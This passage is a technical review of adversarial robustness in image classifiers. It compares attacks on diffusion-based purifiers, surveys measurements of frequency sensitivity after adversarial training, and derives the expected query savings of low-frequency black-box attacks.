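$$\min_{\theta,\delta}\;\ell\big(F_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)+c\,\max\big\{\mathrm{LPIPS}\big(x,F_\theta(x+\delta)\big)-0.05,\;0\big\}$$

The first term is low when the classifier mislabels the purified image. The second term is zero as long as LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares a pretrained network's responses to two images, stays within 0.05. The attacker discards any image that exceeds this limit, which Kassis and colleagues took from earlier work on imperceptible changes.

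This attack has no fixed norm budget. It can change some pixels by much more than 8/255 as long as LPIPS stays low, so its success rates cannot be compared directly with those of norm-bounded attacks.

The attack that Kassis and colleagues call low-frequency also makes high-frequency changes, because its filters do not confine the perturbation to low frequencies as a frequency mask does. The filters blur the original image as well as $\delta$, and removing fine detail is a high-frequency change. For example, weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 turn a row of alternating pixel values (100, 120, 100, 120) into a uniform 110 away from the ends. The change is (+10, −10, +10, −10), which has the highest possible frequency. The weights can also differ sharply from one pixel to the next. Kassis and colleagues show example images but no frequency spectra, so it is unclear how much of the perturbation is low-frequency.

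### What the low-frequency design adds

The clearest comparison uses correct gradients and majority voting for both attacks, with 128 votes on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet. The table shows the accuracy remaining after each attack.

| Images and classifier | Purifier | AutoAttack, norm-bounded | Filter attack, LPIPS-bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | DiffPure | 47.7% | 3.1% |
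| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | GDMP | 32.8% | 0.4% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | DiffPure | 29.7% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | DiffPure | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | GDMP | 32.8% | 0.4% |

Each test used 256 images, so in the first row about 122 images were still classified correctly under AutoAttack and 8 under the filter attack. That gap is too large to be due to chance, and the gradient corrections can't explain it because both attacks used them.

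However, the attacks differ in optimizer, loss and perturbation limit as well as frequency. Running the filter attack without the filters, under the same LPIPS limit, would show what the filters contribute, but Kassis and colleagues report no such test.

In another of their experiments, an older attack called StAdv also defeated the purifiers under majority voting. StAdv shifts pixels by small distances, which changes an image mainly at edges rather than in smooth areas. The damage was hard to notice on CIFAR-10, where the images are already blurry, but severe on ImageNet. Removing the norm budget may therefore be enough to defeat purification on small images. On large ones, the filter attack has the advantage of doing less visible damage than StAdv.

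In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared DiffBreak with their own norm-bounded attack, which is ordinary PGD with gradients averaged over five purifications. They computed perturbations on ImageNet photographs through a fast diffusion purifier, then transferred them to eight others. At a bound of 4/255, their attack had a perceptual distance (LPIPS) of 0.0258. They gave DiffBreak the same LPIPS limit and found it less effective.

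The PGD attack, with no restriction on frequency, succeeded on an average of 80.4% of images across the eight purifiers, which included a simple averaging filter, JPEG compression and five diffusion methods. This counts against the idea that purifiers are weak mainly at low frequencies. But the comparison may not have tested the low-frequency design, because Wang and colleagues describe their DiffBreak entry as averaged gradients with an LPIPS loss and do not mention the filters in that description.

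By their measurement, DiffBreak's original LPIPS limit of 0.05 allows about twice the perceptual distance of a 4/255 PGD attack, if both groups used the same version of LPIPS. The ImageNet rows above compare the filter attack with AutoAttack at 4/255, so the filter attack may simply have been allowed larger perceptual changes.

Kassis and colleagues also tested DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The filter attack reduced accuracy to 0.8%, compared with 2.7% for an ordinary network of the same design. These figures correspond to two and seven correctly classified images out of 256, so adversarial training gave no measurable protection. This is consistent with the earlier argument about worst-case loss, because the attack can exceed the perturbation limit used in training.

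### Spectral attacks that ignore the purifier

Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, reached a much more favorable conclusion about purification. Their attacker rewrites the image with the Fourier transform, which describes each wave by its magnitude $M$ (how strong it is) and phase $\phi$ (where its peaks lie), and then changes either or both:

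$$x'=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\left(M\,\delta_{\mathrm{mag}}\,e^{i(\phi+\delta_{\mathrm{phase}})}\right)+\delta_{\mathrm{pixel}}$$

The last term also allows ordinary pixel changes. The attacker optimizes the chosen terms for up to 1,000 steps, balancing the classifier's loss against the $L_2$ size of the change, again with no fixed budget. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, with DiffPure's method at $t$ = 0.15 as the purifier. ViT-B and Swin-B are vision transformers.

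| Network | Attack | Attacked, no purifier | Attacked, then purified | Clean, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | phase | 12.7% | 67.0% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50 | pixel | 1.2% | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ViT-B | phase | 1.9% | 75.0% | 75.9% |
| ViT-B | pixel | 0.2% | 74.5% | 76.0% |
| Swin-B | phase | 0.0% | 77.4% | 78.8% |
| Swin-B | pixel | 0.1% | 77.3% | 78.8% |

Purification lowers accuracy on clean images, so the last column is the right baseline. Against that baseline, purification undid nearly all the damage.

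However, Amerehi and Healy's attack does not take the purifier into account. They mention computing gradients with the diffusion solver, but the loss they optimize contains only the classifier. They then measure accuracy on the resulting images with and without purification. Their results therefore do not conflict with DiffBreak, where the attacker optimizes through the purifier. They show that purification stops attackers who ignore it. The D1 denoiser also stopped such attackers when their perturbations were unrestricted, but not when they were low-frequency.

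Amerehi and Healy also provide some evidence that lower-frequency perturbations do not survive purification better. The perturbations computed on ResNet-50 were mostly high-frequency, while those computed on the two transformers were mostly middle- and low-frequency. Across all the attacks they tried, purified accuracy fell short of the clean standard by 3 to 6 points on ResNet-50 but by only 1 to 2 points on the transformers.

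This is weak evidence, because the networks differ and Amerehi and Healy do not report the size of the perturbations. The transformers were easier to fool, so the optimizer may have produced smaller perturbations, and noise of about 66 brightness steps would hide those at almost any frequency. The low-frequency perturbations that got past D1 were large enough to see.

They also report that purification beats adversarial training against phase attacks, with 67.8% accuracy versus 49.6% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The comparison seems to give the purifier an advantage, because the ResNet-50 apparently faced perturbations computed directly on it.

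### Purifiers that optimize the image

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, tested the DiffBreak attack on purifiers that start from the input and repeatedly adjust it to make it more probable under the diffusion model, whereas DiffPure follows a fixed sequence of denoising steps. AAOpt, their earlier method, adds a second model that has learned what adversarial perturbations look like, and favors adjustments that make the difference between the input and the cleaned image resemble such a perturbation.

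TARO changes how the purifier uses the diffusion model. At each step, it adds noise to the current image at a low and a high level and denoises both versions. The low-noise estimate $u_f$ keeps fine detail but may also keep the perturbation, while the high-noise estimate $u_c$ loses more of both. TARO then moves the image toward the target

$$u=u_c+\gamma\,(u_f-u_c)$$

where $\gamma$ controls how much fine detail returns. The tested combination of TARO and AAOpt uses $\gamma$ = 1.1, which makes the target $1.1\,u_f-0.1\,u_c$. These weights sum to 1, so any perturbation that appears equally in both estimates passes into the target at full strength. If a smooth perturbation survives even the higher noise level, this mixing cannot remove it, and the protection has to come from AAOpt's model of attacks.

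Wesego and Rooshenas ran the attack on a CIFAR-10 network, averaging gradients over 20 purifications. The last column of the table shows the accuracy when they reused perturbations they had computed on a version of DiffPure.

| Purifier | Attack computed on this purifier | Attack computed on DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| One-step denoising | 0.0% | – |
| DiffPure | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AAOpt | 85.4% | 93.2% |
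| TARO with AAOpt | 90.1% | 94.7% |

The zeros independently reproduce DiffBreak's main finding. Wesego and Rooshenas did not test TARO without AAOpt under this attack, but other tests suggest that AAOpt accounts for much of the combined defense's robustness. Under an $L_2$ attack, TARO alone kept 69.2% accuracy and TARO with AAOpt kept 88.2%. Under AutoAttack with gradients through the whole purifier, the accuracies were 71.1% and 87.5%. Wesego and Rooshenas note that smoother, more widely spread perturbations are harder for TARO alone to correct.

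The test against the DiffBreak attack used only 64 images in each of three trials. AAOpt classified 164 of the 192 correctly, and the combination 173. Even if all 192 images were different, the margin of error would be about five percentage points for AAOpt and four for the combination, so chance could explain the difference between them, but not the difference between either one and DiffPure's 0%.

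A larger uncertainty is whether the attack was strong enough. These purifiers contain an optimization loop, and an attacker has to compute gradients through every step of it. CLIPure, another optimization-based purifier, had a reported accuracy of 91.1% under AutoAttack, which fell to 0.0% when Wesego and Rooshenas restored gradients that had been left out. Their own main tests use a one-step approximation of the loop, while the AutoAttack test above covers all of it. They do not say which method they used for the DiffBreak attack. If they used the approximation, a full attack might lower the 85.4% and 90.1% figures considerably.

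The reused perturbations avoid this problem because the attacker computed them on DiffPure, where they cut accuracy to 0.0%. They left AAOpt at 93.2%, even though both purifiers use the same diffusion model. Either AAOpt's second model detected the perturbations, or they depended on how DiffPure rebuilds an image. If they depended on DiffPure's rebuilding, they did not get through it just by being smooth.

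## Which frequencies adversarially trained models are sensitive to

An attack's success depends on its optimizer, budget and number of steps as well as on the network, so the attacks described so far are only indirect evidence of which frequencies a network is sensitive to. Several groups have measured this sensitivity directly by adding single waves to images, finding the smallest damaging change within each frequency band, or splitting the loss gradient into frequencies. They agree that adversarial training shifts a network's sensitivity toward low frequencies. It is less clear whether adversarial training also makes the network more vulnerable to low-frequency changes than an ordinary network.

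### Errors under one wave at a time

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, introduced the Fourier heat map. Let $U_{i,j}$ be a wave with $i$ cycles down the image and $j$ across it, scaled to an $L_2$ norm of 1. The test image is

$$\tilde{x}_{i,j}=x+r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

where $v$ sets the size of the wave and $r$ is +1 or −1 at random. The experimenter adds the wave to many images, records the network's error rate, and repeats this for every frequency. The heat map is the resulting grid of error rates, with the slowest waves in the center.

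A Fourier frequency index is the number of whole cycles across the image, while a DCT index is the number of half-cycles. A DCT cut-off of 28 on a 224-pixel image, as in Guo and colleagues' query attacks, therefore corresponds to about 14 cycles.

Yin and colleagues tested three CIFAR-10 networks of the same design by adding waves of different frequencies, each with an $L_2$ norm of 4, to the images. The normally trained network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on images with added Gaussian noise both greatly reduced the errors at higher frequencies but increased them at the very lowest.

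Another test used random noise confined to a frequency band, with an $L_2$ norm of 8. The narrowest low-frequency band was three coefficients wide, so it contained only uniform shifts and waves of at most one cycle in each direction. With noise in this band, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the other two.

For the adversarially trained network, however, that ratio does not show added sensitivity to the noise, because the ordinary network already made less than a third as many errors without noise. It misclassified 3.7% of clean test images, while the adversarially trained network misclassified 12.8%. The same difference in clean accuracy appears at the center of the heat maps.

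Yin and colleagues tested models on CIFAR-10-C, a collection of test images with simulated weather, blur, noise and other damage at five severities. Fog, contrast and brightness changes are mostly low-frequency, while noise and blur affect higher frequencies more. The table gives accuracy averaged over the severities, and the percentage points lost relative to clean images, which corrects for differences in clean accuracy.

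| Test images | Ordinary network | Points lost | Adversarially trained network | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | – | 87.3% | – |
| Fog | 90.0% | 6.3 | 72.6% | 14.6 |
| Contrast change | 82.3% | 14.0 | 77.0% | 10.3 |
| Brightness change | 94.9% | 1.3 | 87.1% | 0.2 |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 28.5 | 82.8% | 4.5 |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 39.5 | 80.2% | 7.1 |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy from 90% to 73% in fog and from 82% to 77% under contrast changes, but only the fog result clearly shows a loss of robustness. Fog lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by more than twice as many points as the ordinary network's, whereas contrast changes lowered it by fewer points than the ordinary network's. The adversarially trained network may still be weaker against severe contrast changes than its average accuracy suggests. Yin and colleagues cite an earlier test,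 apparently of different networks, in which adversarial training lowered accuracy under the strongest contrast change from 85.7% to 55.3%.

Their ImageNet maps cover an ordinary ResNet-50, one trained with Gaussian noise and one trained with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations. None of these networks was adversarially trained, so the best-known heat maps of adversarial training come from 32-pixel images. Frequency masks helped attackers on large photographs but not on images this small.

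### Why convolutional networks respond to single waves

A wave that covers the whole image looks like an arbitrary test pattern, but convolutional networks have a structural weakness to it. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, derived this from the mathematics of convolution. A convolutional layer treats waves much as Dong and colleagues' smoothing kernel does. If the image wraps around at its edges, the layer can change a wave's strength and position but not its frequency. With a single channel, a stack of $L$ such layers with nothing between them multiplies the wave of frequency $f$ by

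$$\widehat{W}_L(f)\cdots\widehat{W}_2(f)\,\widehat{W}_1(f)$$

The stack therefore amplifies a single wave most, at the frequency where this product is largest. With several channels, each factor becomes a small matrix, and the most amplified pattern is one wave with a particular mix of colors. Layers that shrink the image blend a few frequencies.

Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, so Tsuzuku and Sato tested the prediction on four ordinary ImageNet networks. They added the same wave to every image. At an $L_\infty$ budget of 20/255, this changed 62% to 76% of the predicted labels, compared with 15% to 20% for random noise. The most damaging waves had mid-range frequencies. A network without convolutions had no comparable weakness to particular frequencies on most of the smaller datasets they tried.

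None of the networks were adversarially trained, so these results are only a baseline. They show that an ordinary ImageNet network has a lot of sensitivity outside the lowest frequencies that adversarial training could remove.

### The distance to a different label in each band

Heat maps use waves that take no account of the image. An attacker would instead choose the most damaging perturbation within a band. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measured how large that perturbation has to be. For a subspace $S$ and a classifier that gives image $x$ the label $F(x)$, they define

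$$\delta_S(x)=\arg\min_{\delta\in S}\lVert\delta\rVert_2\quad\text{such that}\quad F(x+\delta)\neq F(x)$$

and call the length of $\delta_S(x)$ the margin in $S$. A small margin means that a small change in that band is enough to alter the label. Errors on clean images do not inflate this measure, because it starts from whatever label the network gives.

They estimated the margins with DeepFool, a gradient attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. They restricted the perturbations to square blocks of DCT coefficients, moving along the diagonal from the lowest frequencies to the highest. Each estimate is an upper bound on the true margin, since a better search might find a smaller perturbation.

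An ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network's margins were more even across frequencies. PGD adversarial training raised the margins significantly on both datasets and raised them most at high frequencies, even though the high-frequency margin on ImageNet had already been much larger than the perturbations used in training.

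By this measure, PGD training also makes models more robust to low-frequency perturbations, though the gain is smaller than for high-frequency ones. Sharma and colleagues' masked attacks had suggested that adversarially trained models remain vulnerable at low frequencies, but the ImageNet model they attacked used ensemble adversarial training, which Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did not test.

Low frequencies do not seem to be rare in PGD training attacks, contrary to one explanation that Sharma and colleagues considered. On CIFAR-10, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that the energy of the perturbations was concentrated in low frequencies throughout training, with hardly any at high ones. The network still gained most of its robustness at other frequencies.

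They explain this with an artificial dataset in which two features separate the classes, a simple shift of size $\epsilon$ along one direction and a large alternating pattern along another. When $\epsilon$ was below 0.2, the trained network used the alternating pattern and made almost no use of the shift. When $\epsilon$ was above 0.5, it used the shift instead. A small movement of the training points in one direction can therefore change how much a network depends on another direction. They argue that small low-frequency perturbations during training can similarly lead a network to stop using high-frequency features.

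The frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its training data as well as its training method. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies of every ImageNet image and trained a new network on the altered images, the pattern of margins largely reversed. An ordinary network's small low-frequency margins therefore reflect where photographs carry useful information, not just the network's architecture.

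### The share of the gradient at each frequency

Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured sensitivity without adding anything to the image. They take the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and apply the Fourier transform. Because the transform preserves length, each resulting coefficient $G(u,v)$ gives the slope of the loss along the corresponding wave. They then add up the squared coefficients at each distance $k$ from the zero frequency and divide by the total:

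$$P_k=\frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k}\lvert G(u,v)\rvert^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge 1}\lvert G(u,v)\rvert^2}$$

Here $r(u,v)$ is the distance rounded to a whole number, which is roughly the number of cycles across the image. Summing $P_k$ over the low frequencies gives a version of the low-frequency gradient share, the fraction of the gradient's squared length at those frequencies. This version leaves out uniform changes in brightness, which have a distance of zero.

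Ordinary ImageNet networks were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, especially middle ones, though Inception-v3 was more sensitive to low frequencies and a vision transformer to middle and high ones. After PGD adversarial training, every ImageNet design tested was most sensitive to low frequencies. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were most sensitive to high frequencies, so the shift there was larger.

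The spectra of successful attacks show the same pattern. When Yin and colleagues ran PGD on their CIFAR-10 networks, the perturbations were spread evenly over all frequencies for the ordinary network but were mostly low-frequency for the adversarially trained one, with a spectrum resembling that of natural images. This is not independent confirmation, because PGD builds its perturbations from the gradient, and Krishnamachari and colleagues found that the spectra of the gradients and the perturbations closely match.

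*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) extends the comparison to vision transformers. It compares 20-step PGD perturbations for an ordinary and an adversarially trained ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255. It also includes a simple classifier built on the internal responses of a diffusion model. The ordinary transformer relied on middle frequencies more than either of the others. This agrees with the earlier results, but each spectrum was rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the spectra can't be used to compare how robust the networks were at a given frequency.

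These results support the earlier explanation that Kouni and colleagues' gain was small because the gradients of robust source networks contain little for a filter to remove.

But the shift may be less complete on large images than the gradients suggest. Krishnamachari and colleagues also measured how much accuracy dropped when they removed the higher frequencies from test images. Their ImageNet tests used a subset of 25 classes.

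| Images and frequencies kept | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all | 94.9% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10, up to 5 of 16 cycles | 18.6% | 67.5% |
| ImageNet subset, all | 84.6% | 81.8% |
| ImageNet subset, up to 37 of 112 cycles | 77.2% | 75.8% |
| ImageNet subset, up to 20 of 112 cycles | 54.2% | 54.3% |

Keeping only about the lowest third of the spectrum ruined the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy but left the adversarially trained network's mostly intact. On the ImageNet subset, the two networks lost similar amounts of accuracy at both cut-offs, so the adversarially trained one evidently still used information above 20 cycles. The ImageNet result does not contradict the gradient results, because removing information is a different test from adding a harmful wave, but it suggests caution in applying conclusions from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet.

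### A larger low-frequency share without a smaller margin

The gradient share is a proportion, so it can rise at low frequencies even while the network becomes more robust there. The margin formula that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues derive for linear classifiers makes the relation explicit. If $g$ is the lead of the chosen label's score over its nearest rival, and $P_S$ is the projection onto the band, then

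$$\lVert\delta_S\rVert_2=\frac{g}{\lVert P_S\nabla g\rVert_2}$$

Only the length of the gradient within the band matters. Suppose the lead is 6 before and after adversarial training, and training shortens the gradient in both bands, but more at high frequencies.

| | Gradient length, low | Gradient length, high | Low-frequency share | Margin, low | Margin, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3 | 4 | 36% | 2 | 1.5 |
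| After training | 0.6 | 0.2 | 90% | 10 | 30 |

In the margin measurements, the low-frequency share rises from 36% to 90% after adversarial training, yet an attacker limited to low frequencies needs a perturbation five times as large as before. A low-frequency gradient or PGD perturbation therefore shows where the remaining weakness lies, but not how large it is.

Fixed waves and worst-case perturbations also measure different things. The noise band with a 3 × 3 block of coefficients has 27 dimensions across the three color channels. In a linear classifier, a random perturbation in this band typically changes the score about a fifth as much as the worst perturbation of the same size. If the gradient in the band gets shorter, both effects shrink in proportion, so under a linear model the heat map and the margins should give the same result for whether training helped.

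If the heat map and the margin disagree, the size of the waves is a likely reason. A wave with an $L_2$ norm of 4 typically changes each value in a CIFAR-10 image by at least 18/255, more than twice the usual training budget of 8/255. Adversarial training can flatten the loss close to the image without flattening it that far away. Part of the apparent conflict also comes from errors on clean images, which count in the heat map but not in the margin.

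The fog results are harder to dismiss because other groups have found larger losses. Krishnamachari and colleagues compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on the 25-class ImageNet subset, where their clean accuracy differed by less than three points. They report that fog cut accuracy to 44.6% for the ordinary network and 13.7% for the adversarially trained one, while contrast changes cut it to 40.9% and 18.5%. Adversarial training can therefore cause a real loss of robustness to large, mostly low-frequency changes. Those changes are far outside the training budget, and the loss is compatible with better protection against small low-frequency attacks.

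### Whether training can remove the weakness

To make a CIFAR-10 network more robust to low-frequency corruption, Yin and colleagues trained it on "fog noise", random low-frequency noise in which each wave has the same typical strength as in simulated fog. The network became more robust to added low-frequency waves, but it did worse than an ordinary network on the simulated fog itself at every severity. Its accuracy was 91% in the lightest fog and 46% in the heaviest, compared with 96% and 74% for the ordinary network.

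Robustness to random waves therefore did not carry over to a natural change with the same average spectrum. Yin and colleagues suggest that low frequencies are harder to protect because photographs concentrate most of their energy there. A network can ignore high frequencies with little harm, but ignoring low ones removes much of the information it needs to recognize the object. Fog also reduces the object's contrast, an effect that random noise does not reproduce.

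Training on a more structured low-frequency change worked better. Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, fine-tuned an ImageNet network on images with altered contrast. Changing the contrast strengthens or weakens the waves already in a photograph instead of adding unrelated ones. The network performed better on images with fog, frost and brightness changes, and its error on clean images stayed at 11.8% on a 100-class subset. These experiments show what networks can learn about low frequencies, but not whether that can be combined with robustness to attacks, because neither this network nor the fog-noise network was adversarially trained.

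Another approach is to steer the gradient's spectrum directly. Krishnamachari and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss,

$$J+\lambda\sum_{k>N/6}P_k$$

for images $N$ pixels wide, which discourages sensitivity above about 37 cycles on a 224-pixel image. A different version rewards an even spread over frequencies. The table compares the results on the ImageNet subset with those of adversarial training.

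| Training | Clean | Fog | Contrast change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6% | 44.6% | 40.9% |
| Steered toward low frequencies, $\lambda$ = 1 | 83.8% | 46.7% | 46.6% |
| Steered toward an even spread, $\lambda$ = 0.5 | 88.5% | 59.7% | 53.0% |
| PGD adversarial training | 81.8% | 13.7% | 18.5% |

The network steered toward low frequencies did slightly better in fog than the ordinary one, so a general shift toward low frequencies cannot by itself explain the collapse after adversarial training. Adversarial training may concentrate sensitivity in a much narrower band than the 37 cycles allowed here. Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, similarly suspect that PGD-trained networks depend too heavily on a small set of low-frequency features.

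Chan and colleagues combined steering with adversarial training, which tests more directly whether the weakness can be removed. For a single row of frequencies with gradient strengths $M_1,\dots,M_l$, from slow to fast, they measure the bias toward low frequencies by

$$\log B=\sum_{i=1}^{l}\alpha_i\log M_i$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ fall evenly from 1 to −1. The weights sum to zero, so shrinking the whole gradient leaves $B$ unchanged, and the training affects only its shape. The next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy, with a budget of 8/255 for the PGD attack in the last column.

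| Training | Clean | Fog | Contrast change | Gaussian noise | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 86.2% | 75.1% | 48.7% | 0% |
| Ordinary, steered low | 93.1% | 86.6% | 73.5% | 54.3% | 0% |
| One-step adversarial | 84.8% | 63.0% | 44.1% | 69.4% | 0.01% |
| One-step adversarial, steered high | 83.2% | 67.2% | 50.9% | 62.9% | – |
| One-step adversarial, steered low | 79.9% | 56.6% | 42.0% | 76.6% | 46.3% |
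| PGD adversarial | 79.3% | 56.4% | 41.2% | 75.2% | 49.6% |

Steering the one-step network toward high frequencies recovered four points in fog and seven under contrast change, but it remained far below the ordinary network. These gains are uncertain because repeated training runs varied by three to four points. The steered network also lost more than six points under Gaussian noise. Chan and colleagues report that steering also weakened it against PGD.

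Steering toward low frequencies had the opposite effect, raising accuracy under the PGD attack from almost zero to 46.3%, close to the result of full PGD training, and lowering accuracy in fog. The same steering without adversarial examples gave no protection against PGD, so a low-frequency gradient is not sufficient for robustness. But it seems to help one-step training avoid the misleading gradients that make it fail against stronger attacks. If so, undoing the shift could remove some of the robustness that adversarial training provides.

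Some defenses add to the shift toward low-frequency sensitivity. In *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training*, Yan, Yin and colleagues (2022) added a wavelet-based averaging step to adversarially trained networks because they regard adversarial vulnerability as a high-frequency phenomenon. They report low errors at high frequencies on the Fourier heat map, but adversarial training already helps most at those frequencies.

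These training experiments did not include optimized attacks limited to low frequencies, which are the most important test here. Fog and contrast changes are large and are not optimized against the network, while the PGD attacks had no frequency limit. Measuring an adversarially trained ImageNet network's low-frequency margins before and after steering would show whether the training had made it more robust at low frequencies or only shifted its gradient to other frequencies.

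## What the shift in sensitivity predicts about query counts

Adversarial training moves a network's gradient toward low frequencies, which should help a low-frequency query attack relative to a full-space one. It also enlarges the network's margins, which should slow both attacks. The calculation below is original to this reference and estimates both effects. It assumes that the loss is locally linear, meaning it changes in proportion to how far the image moves along the gradient.

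### The expected saving under a linear loss

Let $d$ be the number of values in the image, $\nabla J$ the loss gradient and $F$ a low-frequency subspace with $k$ dimensions. If $P$ is the projection onto $F$, the low-frequency gradient share is

$$a=\frac{\lVert P\nabla J\rVert_2^2}{\lVert\nabla J\rVert_2^2}$$

A query attacker cannot see $\nabla J$, but can add a tiny amount of a pattern $u$ to the image and read off the change in the loss, which gives the slope $u\cdot\nabla J$. Suppose the attacker does this for $q$ random patterns of length 1 in $F$, all at right angles to one another, and adds them up with the slopes as weights:

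$$\hat g=\sum_{i=1}^{q}(u_i\cdot\nabla J)\,u_i$$

The squared cosine of the angle between $\hat g$ and the true gradient measures the quality of the estimate, with 1 being perfect. Here it equals the sum of the squared slopes divided by $\lVert\nabla J\rVert_2^2$. A random direction in $F$ captures on average $1/k$ of the squared length inside $F$, or $a/k$ of the total, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos^2(\hat g,\nabla J)\right]=\frac{aq}{k}$$

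In the full space, $q$ slopes give a squared cosine of $q/d$. To reach a squared cosine of $c$, the full-space attacker therefore needs $cd$ slopes and the low-frequency attacker needs $ck/a$. The predicted query advantage is the ratio of these two counts, $ad/k$.

This holds only if $c$ is no larger than $a$. After measuring $k$ slopes, the low-frequency attacker knows exactly the part of the gradient that lies in $F$, so the squared cosine reaches $a$ and can rise no further.

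The saving in queries comes from knowing in advance where the gradient is likely to be, not from searching a smaller space. A random subspace contains on average $k/d$ of the squared gradient norm, so its predicted advantage is exactly 1, which means no saving. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) proves that the least-squares estimate is optimal for an attacker without such knowledge, and that the NES estimate is nearly as good.

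Two published theorems support the main step. For attackers who see only labels, *QEBA* gives an expected cosine of about $0.8\sqrt{aq/k}$ in high dimensions, and the factor of 0.8 cancels in a comparison of two subspaces. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) has a theorem that implies a squared cosine of $aq/(k+q-1)$ when the patterns are independent rather than orthogonal. The two formulas nearly agree when $q$ is much smaller than $k$.

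The low-frequency attacker needs a larger perturbation in return for this saving. The smallest perturbation in $F$ that changes the label is $1/\sqrt{a}$ times as long as the smallest one in the full space, according to the margin formula of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues.

### Estimating the share from a white-box attack

That price offers a way to estimate $a$ from the restricted white-box attacks that Guo and colleagues ran in 2018. They used the Carlini-Wagner method, which looks for the smallest successful change by minimizing

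$$\max\Big(Z_y-\max_{y'\ne y}Z_{y'}+\kappa,\;0\Big)+\lambda\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2$$

where $Z$ holds the network's scores before they become probabilities, $\kappa$ is the lead that the wrong label must reach and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on size. Under a linear loss, restricting the attack to $F$ multiplies the mean squared error by $1/a$, which gives the last two columns of the table.

| Side length kept | Dimensions | Success | Mean squared error | Implied $a$ | Predicted advantage |
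|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 100% | 2.78 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 6.94 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.40 | 26 |
| 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 16.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.17 | 44 |
| 1/32 | 147 | 56% | 15.6 × 10⁻⁵ | – | – |

The last row gives no usable estimate. Its average error is lower than the error in the row above, which would be impossible if both averages covered the same images, because the smaller subspace lies inside the larger one. The average evidently leaves out the 44% of images on which the attack failed.

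The figure of 0.40 is probably too high as well. *QEBA* reports that a subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions can hold half the gradient's length, so $a$ = 0.25 at a quarter of the side length. On the same network, $a$ cannot be larger at an eighth of the side length. The two figures come from different networks (a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50), but the Carlini-Wagner attack also takes many steps and can follow a curved route through the subspace, which shortens the low-frequency perturbation and makes $a$ look larger than it is at the original image. The estimated advantage of 26 is therefore an upper limit.

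Ordinary networks easily meet the condition that $c$ stay below $a$. Ilyas and colleagues took one sign step of 0.05 in which a randomly chosen 20% of the signs were correct and the rest were random. This fooled an ImageNet classifier on more than 60% of images, although the step's cosine with the correct sign step was only about 0.2, whose square is 0.04.

### Why the measured savings are smaller

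The next table compares attacks that differ mainly in whether the noise is smooth. The ratio $d/k$ is the largest advantage the calculation allows, which an attacker would get if the whole gradient lay in the subspace.

| Attack and network | $d/k$ | Queries, full space | Queries, smooth | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, ResNet-50 (median) | 4 | 22,389 | 12,444 | 1.8 |
| HopSkipJump and QEBA, ResNet-18 (50% success) | 16 | 10,000 | about 6,200 | 1.6 |
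| Random gradient-free, ResNet-50 (average) | 20 | 673 | 429 | 1.6 |
| Random gradient-free, VGG-16 (average) | 20 | 749 | 372 | 2.0 |
| Random gradient-free, Inception-v3 (average) | 36 | 1,309 | 910 | 1.4 |
| SimBA, ResNet-50 (median) | 64 | 944 | 582 | 1.6 |
| SimBA, CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 (average) | varies | 322 | 353 | 0.9 |

On ImageNet, the advantage stays between 1.4 and 2.0 as $d/k$ rises from 4 to 64. In most of these attacks, the query count falls by less than the better gradient estimate would allow.

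The low-frequency NES attack can gain the least. Guo and colleagues kept half the side length for every image, or a quarter of the dimensions, after finding that the attack was not very sensitive to the cut-off. Its advantage could therefore be at most 4. Within an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.03, the attacker uses a fixed number of queries on each step, so smooth noise multiplies the cosine by only $\sqrt{ad/k}$. If the step length is also fixed, the loss changes faster by that factor, so the number of queries falls by a factor of at most 2. The measured factor of 1.8 would then correspond to $a$ = 0.81, which is plausible for half the side length.

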